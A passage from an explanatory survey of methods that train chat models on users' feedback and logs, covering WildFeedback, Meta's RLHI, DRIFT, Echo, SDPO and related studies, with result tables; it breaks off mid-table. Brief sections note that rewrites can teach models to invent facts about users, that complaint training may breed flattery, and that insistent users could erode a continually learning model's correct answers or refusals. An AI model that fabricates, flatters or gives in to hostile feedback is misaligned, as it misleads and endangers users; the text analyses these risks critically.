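Peng and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 20,000 prompts. They chose it over reinforcement learning in the strict sense, which needed too much computing power and was hard to keep stable. In the online version, the current policy wrote eight replies to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In the offline version, the policy wrote four replies to each prompt before training began.

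| Benchmark | Before training | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
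| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

Online training with WildReward raised the average by 4.5 points, about twice as much as with ArmoRM. This is better evidence for WildReward than the reward benchmarks are, because both policies started from the same model and were trained with the same procedure. But ArmoRM was one of the weaker conventional models in the earlier comparison, and a stronger one might have matched WildReward.

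Offline training achieved almost nothing. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fixed replies no longer matched what the policy was writing. This particular setup probably contributed too, since offline DPO had nearly doubled a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues.

The largest gains came on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o mini judged the replies. No users talked to the trained policy. Meta found its model's unwanted goodbyes by reading replies and counting words in a live product. None of the six benchmarks used here would detect such a habit.

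## Preference pairs built from users' corrections

A user's complaint often describes the reply they wanted, but a reward model reduces the complaint to a score. To use the description directly, several research groups have a language model rewrite the criticised reply based on the complaint, then train the agent to prefer the rewrite to the original.

### From a complaint to a training pair

Suppose a user asks for a note to a neighbour whose dog barks. The agent writes a three-paragraph letter that opens with "Dear Neighbour" and cites the council's noise rules. The user replies that the letter is too formal because the neighbour is a friend, and adds that the dog only barks while the neighbour is at work. A classifier labels this reply as feedback. The model then receives the conversation, the feedback and an instruction to revise the letter without mentioning the feedback. It writes a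 few friendly lines saying that the dog seems lonely on workdays.

The training pair has the friendly note as the preferred reply to the original request and the letter as the rejected one. The developer leaves out the complaint so that the model learns to write the friendly note on the first attempt. But while the request is enough to infer that a note between neighbours should be informal, only the complaint includes the times when the dog barks. DPO raises the probability of the whole note, including the detail about workdays, so training on many pairs like this one could teach a model to make up facts about its users.

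The method also assumes that the rewrite is better than the original, which isn't always true. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the replies that agents in LMSYS-Chat-1M gave just before and just after a complaint. The reward model preferred the second reply 58 percent of the time when it was shown the complaint, but only 25 percent of the time when it was shown just the original request. Some second replies are probably fragments, such as one corrected line of code, which make little sense without the first. The reward model preferred GPT-4o-mini's revisions to the original replies 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 61 percent without it, so the quality of the pairs depends heavily on which model does the rewriting.

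### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues built an early version of this method from WildChat. They gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers, and then answered the original request with that summary as an instruction. The new answer became the preferred half of the pair, and ChatGPT's logged reply became the rejected half. The method produced 20,281 pairs.

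In a second version, the model being trained wrote both replies and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. Small models often failed to follow the summary. Shi and colleagues sampled 500 pairs and had GPT-4 judge them, using the summary as a checklist. GPT-4 rated the preferred reply better more than 70 percent of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a small model had. The researchers discarded the small models' pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

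They then trained three small open models to imitate the preferred replies, and trained them further with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset without user feedback, and had GPT-4 choose the better replies. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for reply length.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's replies | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's replies | WildFeedback, own replies | UltraFeedback, own replies |
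|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Models trained on WildFeedback outscored those trained on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But training on UltraFeedback alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. The two datasets also contain different prompts, so WildFeedback's lead may come mostly from WildChat's real, multi-turn requests rather than from users' complaints.

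A test on 540 held-out WildChat requests gives better evidence that the complaints mattered. The Llama model trained on WildFeedback with GPT-4's replies won 45.5 percent of comparisons with its counterpart trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8 percent. When the judge also saw what the user had complained about, the model won 50.8 percent. The judge was GPT-4, which had also written the preferred replies. It agreed with human annotators on 57 percent of such comparisons, while two annotators agreed with each other on 63 percent.

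### Rewrites and personas at Meta

Jin and colleagues at Meta did not use the stronger model. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), Llama-3.1-8B revises its own replies and then trains on the results. They prompt it to follow the user's feedback, avoid making the reply much longer unless the user asked for that, and respect safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

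RLHI also uses personas, which are lists of up to five points about how a user likes the agent to respond. A language model writes each persona from the user's past messages. A persona might include, for example, a preference for numbers and concrete evidence. It then goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Five points can't capture every user's preferences, because Jin and colleagues found some users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice, and others whose needs changed over time.

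Many requests aren't followed by a complaint, so the researchers developed a second way to make pairs, which they call user-based rewards. Llama generates 64 replies, given a request and the persona. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each reply, also using the persona. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The policy keeps generating new candidates during training.

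Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 candidates gives a clear contrast, but it also favours candidates that the reward model has scored wrongly, much as Q-learning favours tokens whose value it overestimates. The problem is worst when the candidates are similar in quality, because the policy then learns mostly from scoring errors.

### DPO with a persona

Both kinds of pair go into a version of DPO that includes the persona. Write $p$ for the persona, $x$ for the conversation, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and rejected replies. The formula is

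$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right)\right]$$

Jin and colleagues call this expression a loss, but it lacks the minus sign of the usual DPO loss. Minimising it would teach the model to favour the rejected replies, so training has to maximise it instead. The missing sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the trained models improved.

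The persona $p$ allows the model to learn from users with conflicting preferences. Suppose two people ask how vaccines work, and one wants two sentences while the other wants a full page. If the policy were trained without $p$, one user's pairs would favor shorter replies and the other's would favor longer replies to the same request. Including $p$ lets the policy learn to write a short reply for the first persona and a long one for the second.

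### Results on users' own requests

To test the models, Jin and colleagues chose 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and held out each user's last five. Each model replied to every user message in those conversations, and OpenAI's o3 compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. o3 also received a persona of the user, based on their earlier conversations, and judged which reply suited that persona better, which followed the request better, and which the user would prefer overall. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against ChatGPT.

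| Model | Suits the persona | Follows the request | Overall | Overall, with a persona in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Fresh replies, written without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Persona-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

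The best overall result, 54.9 percent, is 22.4 points above the untrained model. More than half of that gain, 13.8 points, came from pairs made from fresh replies, which required only a list of requests and a filter that picked good pairs. Using the complaint added 5.7 points, and putting a persona in the prompt when the model answered added another 2.9.

Including personas in the prompt raised the rewrite model's score for suiting the persona from 54.6 to 62.5, but slightly lowered its score for following the request, from 45.5 to 44.5. A model prompted with a user's preference for detail may give a detailed answer even when the user has just asked for a short one.

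None of the 100 users took part in the evaluation. The judge worked from a language model's summary of each user, and the tested model received its own summary of the same conversations. A high score therefore shows that the model's responses fit the judge's summary, and how well they would satisfy the actual user depends on how accurate that summary is.

In a separate study, ten people each judged 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6 percent of the time, and the model trained with persona-based rewards 74.0 percent of the time. These large margins make it unlikely that the gains are a quirk of o3. However, the raters were also standing in for the original users, and the reported results compare the trained models only with the untrained one. The study supports the claim that RLHI improved Llama,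 but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from user feedback.

### How much came from the general reward model

On standard benchmarks, where no user history is available, the model trained with persona-based rewards performed about as well as one trained on the same prompts with a reward that ignored the user. The persona-based model won 77.9 percent of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons after adjustment for length, up from 20.9 percent before training, and the other model won 77.0 percent. On Arena-Hard, the persona-based model scored 64.3 and the other 64.4. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the general reward model and repeated sampling, a combination that Lanchantin and colleagues had already shown could greatly improve a Llama model without personas.

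Without the adjustment for length, the gap on AlpacaEval was much larger, at 83.4 against 73.3 percent, probably because the persona version wrote longer replies, which LLM judges tend to favour. Personas made a clearer difference on the WildChat users, raising the score for suiting the persona by 8.3 points and the overall score by 3.4. This result is plausible because personalisation ought to help here, but the judge scored the same quality that the reward model had selected for.

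### Complaints about replies the model never wrote

Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logs with Llama's, so the rejected replies in the training pairs come from Llama. But the users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, and their complaints may not fit Llama's.

In one WildChat conversation, the user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then complains that it is too short. If Llama's replacement essay is already long enough, the rewriting step will still try to act on the complaint and may make it too long. It is probably more common for the rewrite to leave in a serious mistake that Llama made and ChatGPT avoided, because no user complained about it.

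The quality filter removes some of these cases, but it doesn't separate rewrites that are better because of the user's advice from those that are better for other reasons. Even so, rewrites that used the complaints did better than fresh replies, so many of the complaints must have carried over. Users often want the same things from any agent, such as more detail or a simpler explanation.

A company that trains on its own logs would have less of this mismatch and might gain more. Jin and colleagues expect major improvements from a deployed model that keeps learning in this way, but their experiments used a fixed dataset.

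### Simulated users and mathematics

The reasoning experiment used a simulated user instead of real ones. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," and Llama rewrote the solution. Training on the resulting pairs raised Llama's average score on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

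| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (mathematics) | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 44.9 | 50.1 |

The gains on science and general knowledge are encouraging because the training conversations contained only mathematics. The simulated users never supplied a correct solution, which Jin and colleagues describe as realistic. But they always found the first mistake, and they also said when the final answer was correct despite it. A student asking for help usually can't do either. The simulated users' comments restate careful annotations, which conversation logs were supposed to replace.

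There is also no comparison with rewrites made without the comment. Such rewrites accounted for most of the gain in the WildChat experiment, and they might have done so here.

### DRIFT: real dissatisfaction and fresh replies

Users complain far more often than they praise, so *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built its preference pairs from complaints. The rejected reply in each pair was a ChatGPT reply that a user had disliked. The model being trained wrote the preferred reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. After one pass of DPO, the updated model wrote new preferred replies and was trained again. No reward model checked whether the new replies were better.

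Before the first round, the researchers trained each model on 491 WildFeedback cases in which a user had disliked one reply and liked the revision. They then used about 10,500 conversations in which users were dissatisfied. They compared DRIFT with two existing methods, SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN treats a reply that users liked as better than the model's own reply. In iterative DPO, the model writes both replies but sees the complaint only when writing the one treated as better.

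The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 after two rounds. SPIN used only about 4,000 conversations, because liked replies are scarce.

| Method | WildBench, 7 billion | AlpacaEval, 7 billion | WildBench, 14 billion | AlpacaEval, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 30.9 |
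| Iterative DPO | 46.2 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 42.7 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT raised the WildBench scores by about three points, and the larger model overtook GPT-4o-mini, which scores 57.1. The AlpacaEval results, again adjusted for length, are weaker. The smaller model had already made most of its gain after training on the 491 pairs, and the larger model ended slightly below its score at that stage. Wang and colleagues emphasise the unadjusted win rate, which rose by 9 points for the smaller model. The larger model's WildBench replies also became 22 percent longer, so length may explain part of the improvement there too.

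Wang and colleagues argue that DRIFT works because the two replies in each pair stay different. In iterative DPO, the same model writes both replies, and they can become so alike that the update raises and lowers the probability of nearly the same text. Their proof that DRIFT avoids this problem assumes that a fixed share of pairs contains a clearly better new reply that the model has not yet learned to favour. That assumption already implies that the model still has something to learn.

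It is reasonable to assume that a fresh reply beats the old one in these logs, because most of the rejected replies came from a weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote about three-quarters of the replies in WildChat, scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below either Qwen model before training. The gap would also explain why SPIN did so badly, since it taught Qwen to prefer an older model's replies to its own. A company whose current agent is only slightly better than the one in its logs could not make the same assumption.

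Another experiment raises doubts about what the complaints contributed. When the smaller model wrote its preferred replies without seeing the complaint, it scored 51.0 on WildBench after two rounds, compared with 51.7 when it saw the complaint. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of rejected replies produces the gain. But DRIFT worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had chosen the worse reply and no user had complained. There was no comparison using randomly picked ChatGPT replies as the rejected ones. If those worked equally well, the models would be learning to move away from an older model's style, and user dissatisfaction would contribute little to the gain.

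Continued training did no obvious damage. The smaller model's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth of five rounds and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. Tests for toxic language and compliance with harmful requests showed almost no change. The tests did not cover flattery, a more likely result of training on what annoys users.

### Echo: learning from the user's finished version

All of these methods have a model guess what would have satisfied the user, but in some products users produce the answer themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that developers ended up with. The tool suggests code at the cursor instead of holding a conversation, and the developer can accept the suggestion, edit it or type something else.

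When the tool receives a request, Echo records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the gap between them as the developer works. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo takes whatever now fills the gap as the correct completion. The developer may have written fifty more lines by then, so a second language model trims the completion to the part that the tool could usefully have suggested at the time of the request. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data.

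About one in eleven training examples contains no suggestion, to teach the tool when to suggest nothing. With more of these examples, the tool made suggestions too rarely.

Echo fine-tunes the model to produce the finished code and does not use the rejected suggestion, so it forms no preference pairs. Dong and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 50,000 examples, and over five months the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 37.6 percent with Echo and 25.0 percent with the earlier model. The gain outside Tencent makes it unlikely that the model just learned one company's habits.

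Acceptance rates can also rise because a tool makes fewer and easier suggestions. Inside Tencent, the share of all code that came from the tool grew much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. But it did grow, so fewer and easier suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues also changed the data processing several times during the five months, so it's hard to say how much any one part of the method contributed.

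Finished code is a stronger signal than a complaint because the developer has to keep working with it, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a quick workaround the developer means to replace. Chat logs rarely contain anything comparable. A user who asks for an email usually copies the draft into another program and edits it there, so the log doesn't include the version the user sent.

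## Learning directly from the user's next message

Rewriting a reply takes extra computation, and a poor rewrite can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method that needs no rewrite, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The model calculates the probability of each token in its own reply twice, once without the user's next message and once with it. Training then makes a token more likely if the message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

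### How SDPO scores each token

The method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a reply $y$ to the conversation $x$.
2. The user sends a follow-up message $o$.
3. The same model receives $x$ again, now with $o$ and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It writes nothing new, but calculates how likely each token of the old reply would be given the extra information.
4. The change in each token's log-probability becomes its reward or penalty in a training step.

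For the token in position $i$, the score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The agent replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with the objection | Score |
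|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.4 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.3 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.1 |

The largest penalty falls on the comma, where the reply went beyond one word. After the comma, "water" is a natural continuation whether or not the user objected, so it is penalised less. A single negative reward for the whole reply would have penalised "YES" too.

The same update has a second reading, as distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Here the teacher is the model with the follow-up message and the student is the model without it. The loss adds up the KL divergence between them at every position:

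$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means that training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, so only the student changes. Suppose that after "YES" the student gives the comma a probability of 0.30, ending the reply 0.65 and everything else 0.05. The teacher, which also sees the objection, gives them 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. The KL divergence is 0.49, the negative of the student's average token score at that position. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two readings give the same update on average, and they use the simpler one, which needs scores only for the tokens in the reply.

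This choice also reduces a problem with rewrites, which can include details that only the user's complaint contained, such as when the neighbour's dog barks. SDPO scores the original reply, which doesn't contain those details. The full distillation loss reduces the problem less because it compares probabilities for every possible token, including ones the student could only guess. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes this problem in training where the teacher sees a reference answer. The student can never fully match a teacher that has more information, and SDPO's performance peaked early and then declined.

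### Does the method maximise what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between SDPO and the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values a reply. The derivation makes two assumptions. One is that users choose follow-up messages according to a reward $r(x,y,o)$, with higher-reward messages exponentially more likely:

$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

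The other is that adding the message to the prompt works like Bayes' rule, so that a reply gains probability if it would have made the user's message more likely:

$$\pi(y \mid x,o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x,y)$$

If both hold, the score of a whole reply, averaged over the messages the user might send, is

$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward and $Z$ is a normalising term. Unlike the $Z$ in DPO, this one depends on the reply as well as the conversation, so it can cancel the very differences in reward that training is supposed to pick up.

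Suppose users normally write "thanks" half the time and "that's wrong" the other half. One reply draws "thanks" 90 percent of the time, and another draws "that's wrong" 90 percent of the time. Under the two assumptions, both replies get the same average score, 0.37, because the score measures how strongly a reply changes what the user writes next, in either direction.

Bayes' rule also gives the wrong result for complaints. If a user wrote "I said YES or NO only", the reply probably contained more than one word, so conditioning on the complaint alone should make the comma more likely. A language model makes it less likely because the prompt tells it to use the message as guidance. SDPO therefore seems to depend on the model's ability to infer from a complaint what the user wanted, which the derivation leaves out. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions highly stylised and offer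 the result as intuition, so this problem weakens the theory more than the method.

Real users can also be mistaken, or thank the agent for a poor answer. Even a correct hint may not produce a good teacher. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) cites evidence that a model given a reference solution could not tell its own correct solutions from incorrect ones. That evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where hints differ from users' comments, but SDPO also relies on the model's ability to use a hint to judge its own answers.

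### Results on logged conversations

The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Another model can still score them with and without the follow-up message, but it then trains on a different mix of replies from the one it would write itself. Suppose those models open one reply in ten with a stock apology, and the model being trained does so once in a thousand. Complaints about the apology would get 100 times their proper weight, while the model's own bad habits might not appear in the log.

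Correcting these weights would require the probabilities ChatGPT assigned to its replies, which the logs don't include. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to estimate them by training a model to imitate the logged replies. This made no meaningful difference in early trials, so they accepted the bias.

They trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows scores before and after training, with plain imitation of the logged replies in the last row.

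| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDPO | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B before its DPO stage, SDPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
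| Olmo 3 7B after its DPO stage, SDPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 8.0 → 12.6 | 58.1 → 51.2 |

Most gains are small. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller or less thoroughly trained models get a weaker signal because they interpret follow-up messages less reliably. That would explain the drop on hard prompts, but not why Qwen3-4B gained three times as much on AlpacaEval as the larger Qwen3-8B. The learning rate may have contributed, because the researchers chose it by testing four values on Qwen3-4B and then used it for every model.

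Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT halved its AlpacaEval score, so imitation can't explain SDPO's gains. The paper says imitation lowered scores on every benchmark, but its table shows the creative writing score rising from 8.0 to 12.6.

The study doesn't compare SDPO with other ways of learning from the same feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares them on MemoryBench, which tests how well systems learn from simulated users' feedback. SDPO did slightly better than DPO but hardly improved on the untrained models.

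| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SDPO on corrections only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Full selective method | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Li and colleagues argue that SDPO learns from everything in a message in the same way. In one message, a user may correct a fact, ask for a comparison with cooking and request an unrelated poem. Any good answer to the original request needs the correct fact, but only some readers want the comparison. The selective method uses SDPO only for necessary corrections, trains a second component to decide when to add optional refinements, and ignores the rest.

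The version limited to corrections did better than ordinary SDPO on both models, which supports the argument. But it also included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have helped. As usual when researchers test their own method, they may have tuned it more carefully than the alternatives.

Li and colleagues also had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on. Fully usable feedback appeared in 97.0 percent of the tasks with simulated users but in only 50.4 percent of those from real conversations. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore work less well in a live product.

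### Adapting to one user

All the personalisation experiments for SDPO used simulated users. In the simplest, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to summarise posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user, commenting on each summary, and also judged the results on 256 new prompts. The trained model won more than 85 percent of comparisons with the original after 50 interactions and more than 95 percent after 200. It also matched or beat the original model when the original had the user's preferences written into its prompt.

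In another experiment, the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, so the user now wanted detailed and professional writing. The model soon reversed its style too. In a longer run, they gave Qwen3-8B three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise, and no long lists or heavy formatting. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. All three call for plainer replies, so this was an easy test of whether a model can keep several preferences at once.

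The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They were instructed to comment only on whether the reply suited their preferences. The judge used the same description of the user and ignored factual accuracy, so a model could score well by writing plain, friendly summaries even if they were wrong.

Other researchers have confirmed that SDPO adapts quickly under such conditions. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained three models on feedback from simulated users. With ordinary self-distillation, the models beat their untrained versions in 84.5 to 89.0 percent of comparisons, but in only 57.3 to 69.7 percent when the users' preferences were scattered across several past conversations.

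Hwang and colleagues also point out that when a model trains on raw conversations, nobody can tell which preferences it has learned. They instead keep a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise it as evidence arrives. Adding this list and a summary of past conversations improved results in all nine of their comparisons, though usually by less than five points.

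Hints from users may also be too rare to rely on alone. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent for a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher. A model extracted a hint when the user's response contained a correction, and scored the agent's reply as good, bad or neutral. A response such as "thanks, looks good" contains no hint but still shows that the reply worked. On average, the agent took 29.7 sessions to satisfy the users reliably when trained on hints alone, 14.1 when trained on scores alone, and 10.3 when trained on both.

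Wang and colleagues had to limit how much a single token could affect training, because a hint sometimes changed a token's probability enormously. In the main experiment, they capped the change in log-probability at 1 in either direction, so the comma's score of −2.3 in the earlier example would count as −1. In a separate experiment with tool use, without a cap, half of the replies eventually hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with one.

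Fast adaptation also makes SDPO easier to misuse, because training makes permanent whatever a user can talk the model into during a conversation. Suppose the agent gives a correct date and the user insists on a wrong one. If the objection makes the model change its answer, the correct date loses probability, and the model may repeat the mistake with someone else. If the model keeps its answer, it learns almost nothing. Similarly, if a user keeps demanding dangerous instructions and the model gives in, its original refusal loses probability.

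Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually learning model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, because SDPO cannot by itself tell hostile feedback from benign. They suggest guiding how the model interprets the user's message by adding principles to the prompt that contains it, but they report no test of this.

### When a small model learned on the job, and when it decayed

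Mistaken lessons can also build up without hostile users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small Qwen3 models 30 tasks a day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts a judge accepted as successful. This is simpler than SDPO because the model learns from whole attempts instead of individual tokens. Most of the 127 runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter model in WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores how well a purchase matches a request. Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100.

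The result depended heavily on who judged the attempts. The table gives average scores, and the figures after a year come from separate runs.

| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 | |
| The model itself, given the user's words | 45 | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that waits for a clear verdict from the user | | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

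Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19 percent of test tasks, because it usually ran out of steps first. After two weeks of training on true successes, it bought something in 99 percent, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

When the model judged itself, 17 to 47 percent of the attempts it learned from were failures. These failures probably contributed to the decline, but Kongsilp found that their share only weakly separated good self-judged runs from bad ones. The self-judged runs also included retries and preference pairs, unlike the runs judged by the true outcome. Changing how the model stored what it learned, including freezing older parts, did not prevent the decline.

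Having a separate judge score users' reactions meant the model didn't grade itself, but politeness misled the judge. In one case, the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of five runs collapsed to a score of 3 or less on the first day after learning from such thanks.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, the old judge counted 15.8 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, and the new one counted 1.0 percent. The test probably overstates the new judge's accuracy, because its guidelines included an example almost identical to the one the old judge got wrong.

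Learning from failed attempts did the most visible damage on the first night, when there were few other lessons to outweigh them. Across three versions of the judge, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, all ended at 28 or higher except one that never accepted a lesson. This is stronger evidence of harm than the overall correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures and the final score, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

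But clean lessons were not enough to sustain the gains either. Four of the five runs with the stricter judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in runs judged by the true outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, although earlier runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes testing this explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

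SDPO has not been tested in a comparable way on polite failures. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw that a change of subject sometimes slightly raised the probability of tokens in the previous reply, so warm thanks might also reinforce a failed attempt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that, on tasks where the model has access to correct solutions, SDPO lost performance when training moved to new kinds of data, and GRPO generalised better.

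Users cannot see some failures. In a customer-service benchmark, Kongsilp used simulated customers who could not see whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80 percent of the conversations that the stricter judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. When conversations were judged by their true outcome instead, its success rate also fell, to 13 percent. About three-quarters of those lessons concerned airline bookings, and the model improved there but got worse at retail and telephone support. The retail change is within the noise, since there were only three runs and the tests were small.

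## Conversation logs as test data

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and WildBench, which take their questions from conversation logs. These questions resemble ordinary use more closely than exam questions do. But a logged request has no answer key, so researchers must choose how to score the replies, and that choice affects which models rank highest.

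### What a logged request lacks

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but people rarely ask chat agents multiple-choice questions. Open-ended tests written by researchers are often too simple. Lin, Deng and colleagues note in *WildBench* (2024) that the 805 tasks in AlpacaEval include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat's conversation logs. One user asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and references to ancient Indian history. Requests in WildBench average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval.

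Logged requests are also cheap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPQA's 500 expert-written science questions at over $120,000 and estimates that a language model can sort 200,000 logged requests for about $500. However, the logged requests don't come with correct answers, as GPQA's questions do.

Researchers can score the replies by asking people to vote or by using an LLM judge. The judge may compare each reply with a reference reply or use a checklist of what the user asked for. The table shows how four designs score replies.

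| Test | Requests | Scoring | Measured agreement with people |
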